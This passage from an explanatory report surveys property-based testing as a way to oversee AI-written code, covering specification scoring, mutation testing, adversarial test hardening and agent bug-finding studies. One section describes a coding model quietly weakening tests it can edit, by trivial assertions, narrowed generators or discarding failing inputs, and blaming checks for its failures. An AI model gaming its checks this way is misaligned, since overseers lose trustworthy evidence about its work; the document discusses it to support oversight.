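Chen and colleagues also tested whether a model's specification could help choose among its own programs. Qwen3-32B, an open model, wrote ten programs and one specification for each exercise. The researchers ran the programs on five inputs that the model had also written and picked the program that best satisfied the specification. The chosen program was correct 73.9% of the time, compared with 71.2% for a random choice.

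Five programs picked at random included a correct one 84.1% of the time, so a perfect choice would have been correct at least that often. The model's own specification therefore achieved at most about a fifth of the possible improvement. More test inputs might have helped, but this result is weak support for letting a model judge its own work.

He and colleagues tried using one model to write the code and another to write the properties. When the DeepSeek model wrote both, 76.5% of its LiveCodeBench programs were correct after it used the failures to repair them. The figure was 76.1% when Qwen3-30B wrote the properties and 74.9% when Qwen2.5 did. When Qwen2.5 wrote the code, the figure was 40.0% with its own properties and 42.7% with properties from the stronger DeepSeek model.

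The researchers take this as evidence that the method does not depend on which models share which biases. The skill of the property writer seems to have mattered more than whether it was a different model. But these models are closely related, since the 32B version of DeepSeek-R1 is a Qwen2.5 model that DeepSeek trained further. The experiment also measured only the final success rate, not how many misreadings the two models shared. It gives no reason to think that a second model would have caught the mistake in `common`.

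### Questions for the user

The user could have caught that mistake by answering one question. The tool TiCoder has a model write several versions of the code and some example tests. It prioritizes tests on which the versions produce different outputs, and the user marks each test as right, wrong or undefined. TiCoder then discards versions that are inconsistent with the user's answers.

Lahiri shows how this works for the shared-elements request. TiCoder first asks the user whether [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] should give [2,3], and the user says yes. It then asks whether [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should give [2,2]. The user says no, so TiCoder discards the versions that keep repeats. That second answer would also show that `test_common` checks the wrong requirement.

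*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) presents a user study of TiCoder. According to Lahiri, who worked on the tool, 15 professional developers correctly judged AI-written code 40% of the time without it and 84% with it. They also reported significantly less mental effort when using it. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

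However, the developers approved example tests, not properties. Deciding whether one answer is right is easier than deciding whether a statement holds for every valid input, so reading properties might not help as much. TiCoder can also miss an ambiguity if all the versions of the code are based on the same misreading, because they would then give the same output on every test.

Writing properties takes more skill than answering such questions. *Property-Based Testing in Practice* (Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) reports on 30 interviews at Jane Street, a financial firm that uses property-based testing heavily. Interviewees who answered a background questionnaire had a median of six years' experience with the method.

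Even these developers found properties and generators difficult to write. They mostly used the method where a property was especially easy to find. Some saw designing generators as a distraction from their work, and many weren't sure how well their inputs tested the code. Most programmers have far less practice. Vikram and colleagues found that only 222 of 180,000 Python packages listed Hypothesis as a dependency, though the count probably misses projects that use it only during development.

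The developers were more positive about reading properties. In 18 of the interviews, they discussed the value of properties in code review, where a property can state compactly what a program does. One said they dreaded reading 10,000 lines of tests. This suggests that a model could reasonably draft the properties for the user to review. But these developers were experts, and their interviewers work on property-based testing themselves, so ordinary users may find the review harder.

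### From written requirements to properties

Amazon's coding tool Kiro adds a step that doesn't require users to read code. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* describes an agent that turns the request into written requirements, then a design, a list of tasks and finally code. The requirements are in plain English, so the user can correct a misreading before it reaches the design or the code.

Kiro's *Does your code match your spec?* follows one requirement through this process. The requirement is that a traffic-light simulator must never show green in two directions at once. Kiro rewrites this as the property that, for any sequence of operations, at most one direction is green at every point. It then writes a Hypothesis test with a generator for the operations, and links the test to the original requirement so the user can compare them.

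The example also shows how a property can match its requirement and still be too weak. A simulator that kept every light red forever would pass, so a user would need another property, such as that every direction eventually gets a green light. It would also be worth checking whether the generator ever produces a step that turns a light green, since that step is the most likely to break the rule. None of the three sample inputs Kiro prints includes one, though three samples are too few to show that the generator never produces it.

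These are the vendor's own accounts, and neither includes a controlled comparison with other methods. Kiro acknowledges in a separate list of limitations that if a property is too weak or states the wrong invariant, it will pass even though the behaviour is wrong. Some requirements, such as those that depend heavily on external services, may also be better suited to example tests. If the user approves a wrong requirement without reading it carefully, both the code and the property will be based on it.

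### Who can see and change the properties

A carefully written property is of little use if the coding model can change it. Replacing an assertion with `assert True` is easy to notice, but the model could also make changes that look like ordinary maintenance, such as narrowing a generator's range or adding an `assume` that discards the failing inputs. The safest arrangement is to keep the properties, generators and test settings where the model has no permission to edit them, and to run the tests outside its control.

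The model should still be able to report a mistake in a property, since some properties will be wrong. In Kiro, when the code may be right but disagrees with the specification, the developer decides whether to fix the code, the specification or the test. But the agent still determines which disagreements reach the developer. In SpecGuardBench, when code failed a check that Claude Opus 5 or GLM-5.3 had written, the model nearly always attributed the failure to the check, so an agent may not reliably recognize when to ask the developer.

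Hiding the code from whoever writes the properties can also help. As in FlyCatcher, He and colleagues leave the program under test out of the prompt for writing properties. The property writer gets only the problem statement, which it can still misread, and an example of a correct input and output.

Letting the coding model read the properties makes the request clearer. The two assertions about `remove_duplicates` would have shown the model that the user wanted [1,3,4]. But the model may write code that satisfies the properties and ignores the rest of the request. SpecBench found large gaps between results on visible and held-out tests, which is a reason to withhold some properties as well.

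Suppose an overseer has 20 properties and withholds five at random. The first version of the code violates four of the 20, and the model fixes only the violations that it can see. The chance that at least one of the four is among the withheld properties is:

1 − (15/20 × 14/19 × 13/18 × 12/17) ≈ 0.72

If the code violated only one property, the chance would be 25%. A failure on a withheld property suggests that the rest of the code may also be wrong, including behaviour that no property covers. The drawback is that the model can't use the withheld properties while it works. The overseer should withhold only properties that follow from the written request, because otherwise the model might fail for not guessing an unstated requirement.

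None of the experiments described here compared visible properties with withheld ones, so the size of the benefit of withholding them is unknown. The benefit would also shrink with use, because once the overseer reports a failure, the model can fix that particular problem, and the property no longer gives independent evidence about the next version.

Withholding a property from the model doesn't help when the property and the code share a misreading. The function would still have passed `test_common` if the model that wrote both had not seen the test while writing the function. The properties most worth withholding are therefore those the user wrote or approved, which are also the hardest to replace.

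## How the properties themselves are checked

A user who approves a property needs a way to tell whether it is right. People can test code against a specification, but Lahiri points out that they have nothing similar to test the specification against, because the intent exists only in the user's head. As partial substitutes, a tester can try the property on known right answers, known wrong answers and faulty programs, and can check which inputs the property ran on.

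### Known answers

The request for the shared elements of two lists is again a good example. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, discusses a specification that GPT-4 wrote for it in Dafny, a language whose verifier tries to prove that code meets its contract. In Python, the specification would be:

```python
# every number in the result is in both lists
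assert all(n in a and n in b for n in result)
# no number appears twice in the result
assert len(set(result)) == len(result)
```

Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", their highest grade. The task came with three input-output pairs:

| First list | Second list | Right result |
|---|---|---|
| [3,4,5,6] | [5,7,4,10] | [4,5] |
| [1,2,3,4] | [5,4,3,7] | [3,4] |
| [11,12,14,13] | [17,15,14,13] | [13,14] |

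To check a property for unsoundness, a tester evaluates it on pairs of inputs and correct results, using each correct result in place of the function's output. The soundness score is the share of pairs that the property accepts, which is 3/3 here. This check doesn't need the function's code, so an overseer can do it before the model has written the function.

The check can even catch a misreading if the pairs come from someone who knows the intent. For the duplicates request, which was one of the other tasks, GPT-4 specified that one copy of each number should stay. The task's tests were based on the other reading, so the specification failed.

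Running a property on existing code is a weaker check, because a failure may come from a fault in the code. Vikram and colleagues ran each of their tests 1,000 times on established library functions and treated any failed assertion as unsound. Measured against human labels, this method caught 97% of the unsound tests and never flagged a sound one. It assumes that the code is right, which is reasonable for NumPy but much less so for code a model has just written.

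### Wrong answers

GPT-4's specification requires every number in the result to be shared, but it doesn't require the result to include every shared number, so an empty list always satisfies it.

Lahiri finds such gaps with a tool that corrupts the known answers to make up to five wrong outputs per pair. It flips true and false, raises or lowers a number by a random amount, and drops an element from a list or inserts a random one. The completeness score is the fraction of these wrong outputs that the specification rejects.

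The repair is to change the implication to an equivalence, so that a number is in the result if and only if it is in both lists:

```python
assert set(result) == set(a) & set(b)
assert len(set(result)) == len(result)
```

The table shows both versions on the first pair. Lahiri names the outputs [4] and [5], and the other three outputs are made-up examples of what the tool could produce.

| Output | Original | Repaired |
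|---|---|---|
| [4,5] (right) | accepts | accepts |
| [4] | accepts | rejects |
| [5] | accepts | rejects |
| [4,5,9] | rejects | rejects |
| [8,4,5] | rejects | rejects |
| [4,2,5] | rejects | rejects |

The original rejects three of the five wrong outputs and scores 0.6, as Lahiri reports. With the same mix of corruptions on all three pairs, the original rejects 9 of 15 wrong outputs, and the repaired version rejects all 15.

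These scores depend heavily on which corruptions the tool makes. The original would have scored 100% if the tool had only inserted numbers, and 0% if it had only dropped them. The wrong outputs that a property accepts are therefore more useful than its score. An author who sees that the property accepts [4] can tell what is missing from it.

Lahiri applied the tool to 64 Dafny specifications. With few exceptions, those that reviewers had labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those labelled weak scored below it. The exceptions included at least three specifications that had been labelled strong but had gaps. One was meant to specify the largest difference between two numbers in a list, but it required only that the result be at least as large as every difference, so it would accept 1,000 for the list [1,5].

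Random corruptions can be too easy to reject, so *SpecRL* (2026) instead prompts a model for plausible wrong outputs, such as values that are off by one. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) tries random outputs and small changes to the right one, looking for any that the property accepts. This search assumes that each input has only one right output. When the task is to return the shared elements in any order, [5,4] is as correct as [4,5], so the search would report a gap in the property that isn't there.

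### A perfect score for the wrong property

The property in `test_common`, from the example of a shared misreading, keeps repeated numbers. It accepts all three correct results and rejects all 15 corruptions, so it gets perfect scores for soundness and completeness, although it is wrong for a user who wants each shared number once.

None of the lists contains a repeated element, so the pairs cannot distinguish the two readings. A fourth pair, with inputs [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] and correct result [2], can. The repaired specification accepts this result, but the property in `test_common` requires [2,2], so the property's soundness score falls to 3/4. This one pair, which tests the ambiguity directly, revealed more than all 15 corruptions. It is the same case that TiCoder asked the user about.

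### Preconditions that exclude too much

A property can also pass because few inputs meet its precondition. From the start, the general form has been pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x)), which is true of every program if no input meets the precondition.

*Spec-Harness* (2026) gives a milder example, a Java method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A model wrote a precondition that excludes valid inputs such as "+" and "~". The model's postcondition requires only that a lower-case letter give some upper-case letter, so a method that turned "a" into "Q" would pass. A verifier still accepted the specification. A single completeness score would not show that the precondition needs to be loosened and the postcondition tightened.

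Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, avoid rewarding this fault. They count a wrong output as caught only if its input meets the precondition, so a specification gets no credit for refusing to consider the input. (Like Barr and colleagues, they use "sound" and "complete" the other way round.)

### Mutants of the program

A corrupted output may be one that no real program would return. Mutation testing gets wrong outputs from faulty programs instead. Bartocci, Mariani and colleagues (2023), in *Property-Based Mutation Testing*, define the ordinary mutation score as:

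caught mutants / (valid mutants − equivalent mutants)

A valid mutant is one that compiles, and an equivalent mutant behaves like the original on every input. Suppose a tool makes 20 mutants, of which one doesn't compile, three are equivalent and 12 fail the tests. The score is 12/(19 − 3), or 75%. No algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant, so some usually stay in the count and lower the score.

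The method rests on two assumptions. The first is that programmers mostly make small mistakes, so their programs are nearly correct. The second is that tests that catch simple faults will also catch most complex ones. The first assumption fails when a model misreads a request.

Small edits to the code may also be unrelated to the property being checked. Vikram and colleagues therefore made property mutants, which run the real function and then alter its output to break one property. One mutant of NumPy's `cumsum` returns the running totals in reverse order. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to extract five properties from each function's documentation and write five mutants for each property. A test covers a property if it catches at least one of that property's mutants.

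Mutation scores and property coverage can favor different methods. With a single prompt, GPT-4's tests caught 80% of the mutants they ran on. When GPT-4 listed the properties first and then wrote a test for each, its tests caught 52%. But the single prompt covered only 7% of the 200 properties, compared with 20.5% for the second method, so an overseer who saw only the mutation scores would have picked the worse method. The mutation scores included only tests that ran without errors and asserted nothing false. The single prompt produced 54 such tests and the second method produced 306.

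The reversed `cumsum` also shows that the standard used to judge properties can be wrong. It was meant to break a property GPT-4 had invented, that running totals never decrease. That property is false when the input contains negative numbers. For example, the running totals of [3, −1] are 3 and 2. The mutant is still useful because its reversed output is wrong.

### PROBE and the search for loopholes

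An adversary can look for the particular faults that a property misses. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Superficial Tests*, present PROBE, a system in which one agent writes a property-based test and another tries to cheat it:

1. PROBE reads the function's code to find which inputs it rejects. For example, Python's `covariance` function needs two lists of equal length with at least two elements, so the test should generate such lists.
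2. A planning agent looks for related functions, such as an encoder and its decoder, and proposes properties. It must give evidence for each one, such as a line of documentation or a mathematical identity.
3. A writing agent turns a property into a test, and PROBE runs it on the real function.
4. If the test passes, the adversary tries to write a wrong function that passes it too.
5. If the adversary succeeds, the agents strengthen the property and go back to step 3. Otherwise, PROBE keeps the test.

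If the property for a sorting function only requires the output to be in order, the adversary could write a function that ignores its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on. The agents would then have to add something like the permutation check from the quicksort test.

The design assumes that finding a single loophole is easier than writing a property that has none. The argument by He and colleagues about checking answers also relies on one task being easier than another.

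Li and colleagues compared mutation scores on the 82 functions (695 mutants) for which every system had produced a test that passed on the original code.

| Model | Score alone | Score with PROBE | Cost alone | Cost with PROBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 68.2% | 78.0% | $12.23 | $35.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.2% | 77.3% | $0.41 | $6.07 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 76.7% | $18.89 | $86.10 |

The best system without PROBE was GPT-5 with retrieved context from the code repository, at 73.1%. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.8%.

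The researchers tested how much each part mattered by removing one at a time, using a somewhat different set of functions. Scores fell by 7.5 to 11.6 percentage points without the adversary, and by 4.2 to 6.8 without the search for related functions. The adversary helps, but removing it also removes several rounds of work, so some of the loss may come from less effort. A comparison with an agent that revised its test the same number of times without an adversary would have separated the adversary's effect from that of the extra work.

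Surviving the adversary is limited evidence that a property is strong. In the published algorithm, the game ends the first time the adversary fails, so a weak property can survive one poor attempt. The adversary also judges whether its own function is wrong. If it wrote a version of `common` that returned the numbers in a different but acceptable order, and wrongly treated it as incorrect, the agents might tighten the property to require the original order. The new property would be unsound, but the real function would still pass it.

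Three PhD students reviewed 20 tests from each of four systems. They judged 19 of PROBE's tests fully correct, 20 of Claude Code's, 14 from GPT-5 with retrieval and 13 from DeepSeek alone. PROBE's one failure involved a function called `compare` in SymPy, a mathematics library. According to the documentation, `compare` returns "<" if a < b. PROBE's test assumed that x² should therefore count as less than x³, but the function compares broad classes of growth, and all powers of x are in the same class. The planner had given evidence for its property, as the system required, but had misinterpreted it.

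PROBE also found bugs in released software. Using a smaller model, Li and colleagues ran it on 8 modules of Python's standard library and 13 other packages. They screened the reports by hand and sent the developers 56 that they could reproduce and understand. The developers confirmed 45 and fixed 32, and settled five of the confirmed reports by changing the documentation. Because of the screening, 45 out of 56 doesn't measure how often PROBE itself is right. In one case, the package `cryptography` wrote out a name containing a single space as text that it could not read back.

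### Checking the generator

Even the repaired specification for shared elements needs suitable test inputs. If the generator draws two lists of five integers below a million, only about 25 in a million pairs of lists share a number, so a function that always returns an empty list would pass nearly every run.

The tester can see this by counting how many inputs have the feature that matters. In Hypothesis, calling `event` inside the test labels each input, and the library can print the share of inputs with each label. For this property, a tester would label each input by whether the lists have a number in common and whether either list contains a repeated number.

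The share of inputs a filter discards is also worth checking, but a low share doesn't mean the filter is harmless. The filter that hid the quicksort bug would discard about 70% of five-number lists drawn from 0 to 9, which should make a tester suspicious, but only 0.001% of five-number lists drawn from numbers below a million.

Some assertions never run. Vikram and colleagues show a test that GPT-4 wrote for `isocalendar`, a Python function that gives the week number of a date. The test builds a date from a random year, month and day, and skips its checks if Python raises a `ValueError`, as it does for 30 February. But the call to `isocalendar` is in the same `try` block, so if a faulty version raised that error for every date, the test would skip every assertion and pass. A tester can check whether an assertion ever runs by temporarily replacing it with `assert False`. If the test still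 passes, the assertion was never reached.

The same test contains an unsound assertion that rarely fails. It doesn't allow for dates in early January that belong to the last week of the previous year, such as 1 January 2021. This affects about one date in 430. If the dates were uniformly random, 100 inputs would reveal the mistake about 21% of the time, and 1,000 inputs about 90%. A property can therefore pass a hundred times on correct code and still raise false alarms later.

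When a test misses a mutant, the cause may be a weak property or poor inputs. Bartocci and colleagues separate the two causes by counting only mutants that can violate the property on some input. One of their examples is a controller for a car's automatic transmission, which must keep the engine speed and vehicle speed below set limits. Several tests made a mutant produce different speeds from the original, but the speeds stayed within the limits. An ordinary mutation score would count that mutant as caught, even though the property held in those tests.

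Their score measures how well the inputs exercise a property, but not how good the property is. The calculation excludes mutants that can't violate the property, so a weak property can get a perfect score. For the property `true`, it would exclude every mutant.

Adding one well-chosen input to a check can catch many more wrong programs. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) reports on programs that models repaired after a software library changed. When the open model gpt-oss-20b wrote wrong programs that ran without errors on a typical input, adding one edge-case input cut the share wrongly accepted from 52% to 11%. The stronger GPT-5.6-luna wrote few wrong programs, but they were harder to catch, and the share fell only from 71% to 48%.

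### Agreement between specifications

If no known answers are available, an overseer could have a model write the specification many times and keep the most common version. Dai and colleagues show how this can fail. In their example, the task is to find the position of the last number in a list that is smaller than the one before it, or to return −1 if there is none. Of 30 specifications from one model, five were correct. Eight made the same mistake of always allowing −1 as an answer, so a vote would have chosen the faulty version.

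One remedy is to make the model express the request in two different ways. An algorithm cuts up the model's first drafts and builds two small formal languages from the pieces, so that the same draft has a different structure in each. The model then writes specifications in both languages, and the system accepts a specification only if a solver proves it equivalent to one in the other language.

This reduced shared mistakes, but not by much. When two specifications were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 21.9% of the time on HumanEval+, down from 25.2% with a single language. On the contest problems of LiveCodeBench, the rate fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. Many of the accepted specifications were still wrong. Across models and benchmarks, 44% to 69% of them passed every test for soundness and completeness, compared with 26% to 63% for voting.

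The method also gave no answer much more often than voting did. It accepted a specification for 30% of the HumanEval+ tasks, compared with 73% for voting. The model's first drafts included a correct specification for only 39% of the tasks, so voting must have accepted many wrong ones.

Disagreement between specifications also exposed a gap in one task's description. The task was to decide whether any rotation of a second word appears inside a first word, but the description didn't cover an empty second word. Most specifications in one language required the answer "false" in that case, and all ten in the other required "true". This doesn't show which answer the user wants, but it shows that the user should be asked how to handle an empty second word.

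### Reading the property

People seem fairly reliable at judging whether a stated property is true. In the study by Vikram and colleagues, two raters agreed closely on which of 219 assertions were sound. Their kappa was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The three students who reviewed 80 tests for Li and colleagues were unanimous on 73.

Noticing what a property leaves out may be harder. The reviewers who labelled the shared-elements specification "strong" had read two correct statements, with nothing to show them that a third was missing. The 64 specifications contained at least three gaps of this kind. The sample is small, but it suggests that unaided reading is not a reliable way to judge completeness.

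These studies measured whether readers agreed with each other or with a tool, not whether they would have done better or worse by reading the code. Neither the interviews by Goldstein and colleagues nor the TiCoder study made that comparison. A two-line property is plausibly easier to check than a long function, especially when the property is simple, but this evidence doesn't show how much easier.

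An overseer can make a specification easier to read by turning its gaps into questions. For GPT-4's specification, the overseer would ask the user whether an empty list is an acceptable answer for [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10]. The user can say no without understanding implications or equivalences. This combines the search for wrong answers with the kind of judgement that worked well in the TiCoder study.

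### Checks on the checks

Each of these methods depends on something that could be wrong. In three of the tasks Lahiri examined, a specification labelled strong failed the soundness check because someone had miscopied the expected answer. One test gave the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125, so a correct specification failed.

Mutants have to represent mistakes that nobody has seen yet. Endres and colleagues doubted that edits to one or two operators resemble real bugs, so they collected wrong programs that models had written for the same task. These are more natural, but they still represent only the mistakes in the sample. The number of mutants also affects the result. In Zhang and Zhai's benchmark, 33% of GPT-5's sets of postconditions counted as complete when tested against a tenth of the mutants, and 26% when tested against all of them.

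Having a model review the contracts as well doesn't reliably show whether they are correct. *Accepted but Wrong* had GPT-5.6-luna audit 73 contracts, and the model flagged 34, 20 of them for being stricter than the requirement. Three people then reviewed 40 of the contracts for strictness without seeing the model's verdicts. None of them agreed with any of the model's 11 objections in that sample, and a majority judged one contract too strict that the model had not flagged for strictness. Two separate audits by the model had agreed on 91% of the items, so its consistency was a poor guide to its accuracy. One of the three human reviewers had helped write the contracts, which weakens the human review.

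The most serious failure occurs when every layer of checks comes from the same source. If the model that misread the shared-elements request also wrote the known answers, the mutants and the adversary, all of them could be based on the same mistaken assumption that repeats should stay. The property would then pass every check, and would probably pass another one from the same model too.

But imperfect layers of checks can still be useful. The miscopied cube was found because it did not match the specification, and a person could tell which was wrong by working out 5 × 5 × 5. Checks from different sources are likely to fail in different places, and each mismatch gives the user a specific case to decide. The chain of checks can end at a case simple enough for the user to judge directly, such as whether [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should give [2].

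## What happens after a check fails

A failed check gives the overseer a counterexample but not the reason for it. The code may be wrong, the property may be wrong, or the generator may have produced an input that the code doesn't have to handle. For example, a generator of floating-point numbers may produce the special value NaN ("not a number"), for which many functions meant for ordinary numbers have no sensible answer.

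The code and the property can also both be wrong. In a developer tool for Amazon's cloud, the function `item_hash` reduces any piece of data to a short code called a hash. An AI agent tested the property that different lists have different hashes. The test failed because every list had the same hash. The programmer had sorted each list with a Python method that returns `None`, and the function hashed that value instead of the sorted list.

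This was a real bug, but the property was wrong too. The function was supposed to sort a list's elements before hashing them, apparently so that their order wouldn't matter, and the agent's patch keeps the sorting. [1,2] and [2,1] therefore still have the same hash, so the test would still fail on that pair.

### Three questions about a failure

The agent was Agentic-PBT, which Maaz and colleagues wrote as a long prompt for the coding agent Claude Code. Given a Python module, it reads the code and documentation, proposes properties, writes Hypothesis tests and runs them. For failed tests, the prompt includes a rubric that separates real bugs from false alarms:

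1. Does the failure reproduce? The same input should fail every time, and a short script should trigger the failure without the test.
2. Can callers pass this input? If all the code that calls a function checks its inputs first, a failure on an unchecked input is a false alarm.
3. Does the code claim this property? A description that promises a sorted list is enough, but a mathematical law that the agent merely assumed is not.

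The agent then considers whether the bug would affect real users. If it decides that a failure is a false alarm, it changes the test and runs it again. Otherwise it writes a bug report.

One bug that meets all three conditions was in NumPy's `wald` function, which draws random numbers from a distribution with only positive values. For very large means, the function returned some negative numbers. The agent's script fixes the random seed, so every run produces the same negative numbers. The input was valid because the documentation requires only that the mean be positive. The documentation also names the distribution, which establishes that every output should be positive.

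The third question is often harder to answer from the code. The web library `requests` has a class, `LookupDict`, that inherits from Python's dictionary class. The agent reasonably tested whether `LookupDict` behaves like a dictionary, and it doesn't. But a maintainer had explained in a 2022 discussion that it was not supposed to.

The agent made a similar mistake with a function in the `dateutil` library that calculates the date of Easter. It tested the property that Easter always falls on a Sunday, which failed for the year 2480, when one method gave Friday 19 April. According to Hypothesis's article about the agent, the function can give Easter's date in the older Julian calendar, and that date need not be a Sunday in the modern calendar. The maintainers said that this was intended. The same bug report also listed an Orthodox Easter in May as an error, although Orthodox Easter fell on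 5 May in 2024.

The test printed in that report could never have failed, because it catches every exception, including the ones that failed assertions raise. Only a separate script in the report shows the Friday date. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes another run in which the agent noticed the same mistake in a test that had passed. The agent removed the code that caught the exceptions, and the test then exposed a real bug. Rerunning the exact test in a bug report is therefore a good first step.

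### How many of the 984 reports were valid

Maaz and colleagues ran the agent with Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules from 100 Python packages. They picked 15 packages from Python's standard library and 15 other well-known ones, and drew the remaining 70 at random from the 5,000 most downloaded. The agent wrote 984 bug reports at a cost of $5.56 each.

Opus 4.1 scored all the bug reports against a rubric designed to remove clear false alarms, and the researchers drew 50 at random from the top 80%. Two researchers judged each report separately and then discussed their disagreements. They concluded that 28 of the 50 were valid bugs (56%, with a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 70%), but that only 16 were both valid and worth reporting to the maintainers.

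The 56% applies to the top 80% of reports. If the bottom fifth contained no valid bugs, about 45% of all 984 reports would be valid, and each valid bug would cost about $12.40 in model fees instead of the paper's $9.93. The sample also may not have been random, because the later article by Maaz and colleagues describes the 50 reports as manually selected. If the researchers did choose them by hand, the confidence interval means little.

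The two reviewers often disagreed at first, with a kappa of 0.31. Raters in the study by Vikram and colleagues had a kappa of 0.86 when they judged whether assertions were sound. Deciding whether a failure is a bug seems harder than deciding whether a statement about a function is true, probably because it also requires judging what the developers intended.

Maaz and colleagues then wrote a stricter rubric, and Opus 4.1 gave full marks to 21 reports, of which 18 were valid and 17 were worth reporting. This rate is much better, but if 56% of the top 80% of reports were valid, that group contained about 440 valid reports, and the 21 with full marks included only 4% of them.

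### Failures in databases, compilers and other large programs

Naziri and colleagues ran Agentic-PBT with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ten programs from five domains: deep learning libraries, databases, system software, compilers, and engines that run language models. Many of these programs take text in their own language, such as database queries, which makes invalid inputs easier to generate by mistake.

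One test checks PostgreSQL's `nth_value`. For each row of a table, a query can define a frame, which is a range of rows around that row. `nth_value(v, n)` returns the value v from the nth row of the frame. Another function, `array_agg(v)`, returns all the values in the frame as a list, so the nth item in that list should be the same. Slightly rearranged and with some names changed, the test is:

```python
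@given(table=tables, order=orderings, frame=frames(), n=st.integers(1, 6))
def test_nth_value(table, order, frame, n):
    window = f"(ORDER BY {order} {frame})"
    query = f"""
        SELECT array_agg(v) OVER w, nth_value(v, {n}) OVER w
        FROM ({to_sql(table)}) AS t(k, v)
        WINDOW w AS {window}
    """
    result = run(query)
    assume(result.ok)
    for values, nth in result.rows:
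        expected = values[n - 1] if len(values or []) >= n else None
        assert nth == expected
```

The generator for frames is custom because a frame's end must not come before its start. Sort keys come from a narrow range so that rows often tie. The test fails on a table with three rows, where NULL marks a missing entry:

| Row | Sort key k | Value v |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | NULL |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
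| 3 | NULL | 0 |

The frame contains every row after the current one, except rows with the same key. For row 1, that leaves only row 3, because row 2 has the same key, so the first value in the frame is 0. `array_agg` returns a list containing 0, but `nth_value` returns NULL.

A reviewer can answer the three questions quickly here. The query is short enough to rerun, PostgreSQL accepted it as valid, and the property follows from the documented meaning of `nth_value`. The reviewer can then work through three rows by hand to see which of the two functions is wrong, since their disagreement alone does not show this.

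Naziri and colleagues tested 30 features of each program, at about $2.20 per feature in model fees. The property came from documentation in 78% of the tests and from code, a weaker basis, in another 14%. For the engines that run language models, 38% came from code.

The tests produced 627 distinct failures. Two researchers classified a random sample of 30 and judged 9 (30%) to be real, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 48%. Applied to all 627 failures, that interval would mean between 104 and 300 real ones. The property-writing tool by Vikram and colleagues, which does not run or revise its tests, had 4 real failures out of 30, but the samples are too small to establish a difference.

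The drop from 56% to 30% doesn't mean that the newer model was worse, because the two studies used different programs and counting methods. Maaz and colleagues counted reports that the agent wrote after deciding it had found a bug, and left out the lowest-scoring fifth. Naziri and colleagues ran the finished tests for longer and counted every distinct failure.

In a separate search for bugs, Naziri and colleagues tested 742 features. An AI agent discarded failures it judged to be false alarms and merged any duplicates. The researchers then read each remaining failure they wanted to report, reproduced it on the program's newest version, and filed 180 reports.

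| Maintainers' response | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed as a new bug | 65 |
| Confirmed, but someone else had already reported it | 44 |
| Rejected | 3 |
| No decision yet | 68 |

The maintainers had fixed 23 of the 65 new bugs. A bug that someone else had reported counted as new only if the first report came after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have reproduced the report from that data.

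Only 24 of the 180 reports involved crashes, hangs or uncaught exceptions. The others described wrong results, which a test can detect only if it has a property to check them against. At the first experiment's cost per feature, the fees would come to about $25 per new confirmed bug, but they were probably higher because these sessions could run longer.

Maintainers rejected only 2% of the reports, but the share of false alarms among the agent's failures could be higher, because people had already removed the ones they recognised and 68 reports were still waiting for a decision.

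### Behaviour that the output doesn't reveal

Some properties are hard to check even with good documentation, because the program's output doesn't show the behaviour they describe. Naziri and colleagues call this low observability. For example, a line in a configuration file for the job scheduler cronie can define a setting or schedule a job. The manual explains how to tell the two apart, but cronie doesn't print how it interpreted each line.

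The agent found an indirect way to tell whether cronie reads a line as a setting or a job. cronie allows at most 1,000 settings, so the test writes a file with 1,000 settings and adds the line in question. One more setting would exceed the limit and cause an error, but a job would not, so the result shows how cronie interpreted the line.

Such a test is clever, but its failures are harder to interpret because it depends on a limit unrelated to the property. If a later version of cronie allowed 2,000 settings, it would accept the file however it read the line, and the test would fail even when cronie had correctly read the line as a setting. An assertion inside cronie could check the interpretation directly. Naziri and colleagues suggest adding probes that expose such decisions, but they did not try it.

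### Reviewing a hundred failures

Suppose a reviewer has 100 failures to go through. Maaz and colleagues paid three experts to check high-priority bugs, which took an average of one hour per bug. At that speed, the measured rates give the following results:

| What the reviewer reads | Real bugs among 100 | Hours per real bug |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct failures, at Naziri and colleagues' rate | 30 (17–48) | 3.3 |
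| Agent's bug reports, at Maaz and colleagues' rate | 56 (42–70) | 1.8 |
| Only reports with full marks | 86 (65–95) | 1.2 |

The range in the last row is a rough calculation based on 18 of 21 reports being valid. Getting 100 reports with full marks would take nearly 4,700 in total.

People's time is by far the largest cost. A hundred of the agent's reports cost $556 in model fees, but reviewing them for an hour each at, say, $100 an hour would cost $10,000. Reviewers who know the code would probably need less time, and they can stop early when a failure doesn't reproduce. Even at ten minutes per report, though, review would cost about three times as much as the model fees.

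The rates from released libraries may not apply to code that a model has just written. NumPy has had years of testing by its users, so an unexpected failure there is more likely to come from a wrong test. The share of failures that are real depends on how often the code is faulty. If a fraction q of changes is faulty, and a check rejects a fraction d of faulty changes and f of correct ones, that share is:

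dq / (dq + f(1 − q))

With the rates of GPT-5.6 Sol's checks in SpecGuardBench (d = 0.78 and f = 0.04), the share varies widely:

| Faulty changes | Share of failures that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 16% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% |
| 1 in 3 | 91% |

An overseer should record how past failures turned out for each model and kind of task. They should suspect the code more when a check fails in a large new component than when it fails in a function that has worked for years.

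*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) describes a setting closer to everyday code review, where automatically written tests check new changes for bugs before they go into use. The researchers used fixed rules and language models to assess the failures, which reduced the load on human reviewers by 70%. They reported 41 possible bugs to engineers, who confirmed only eight. But four of the eight would have caused serious failures, so reading the 41 reports was probably worthwhile.

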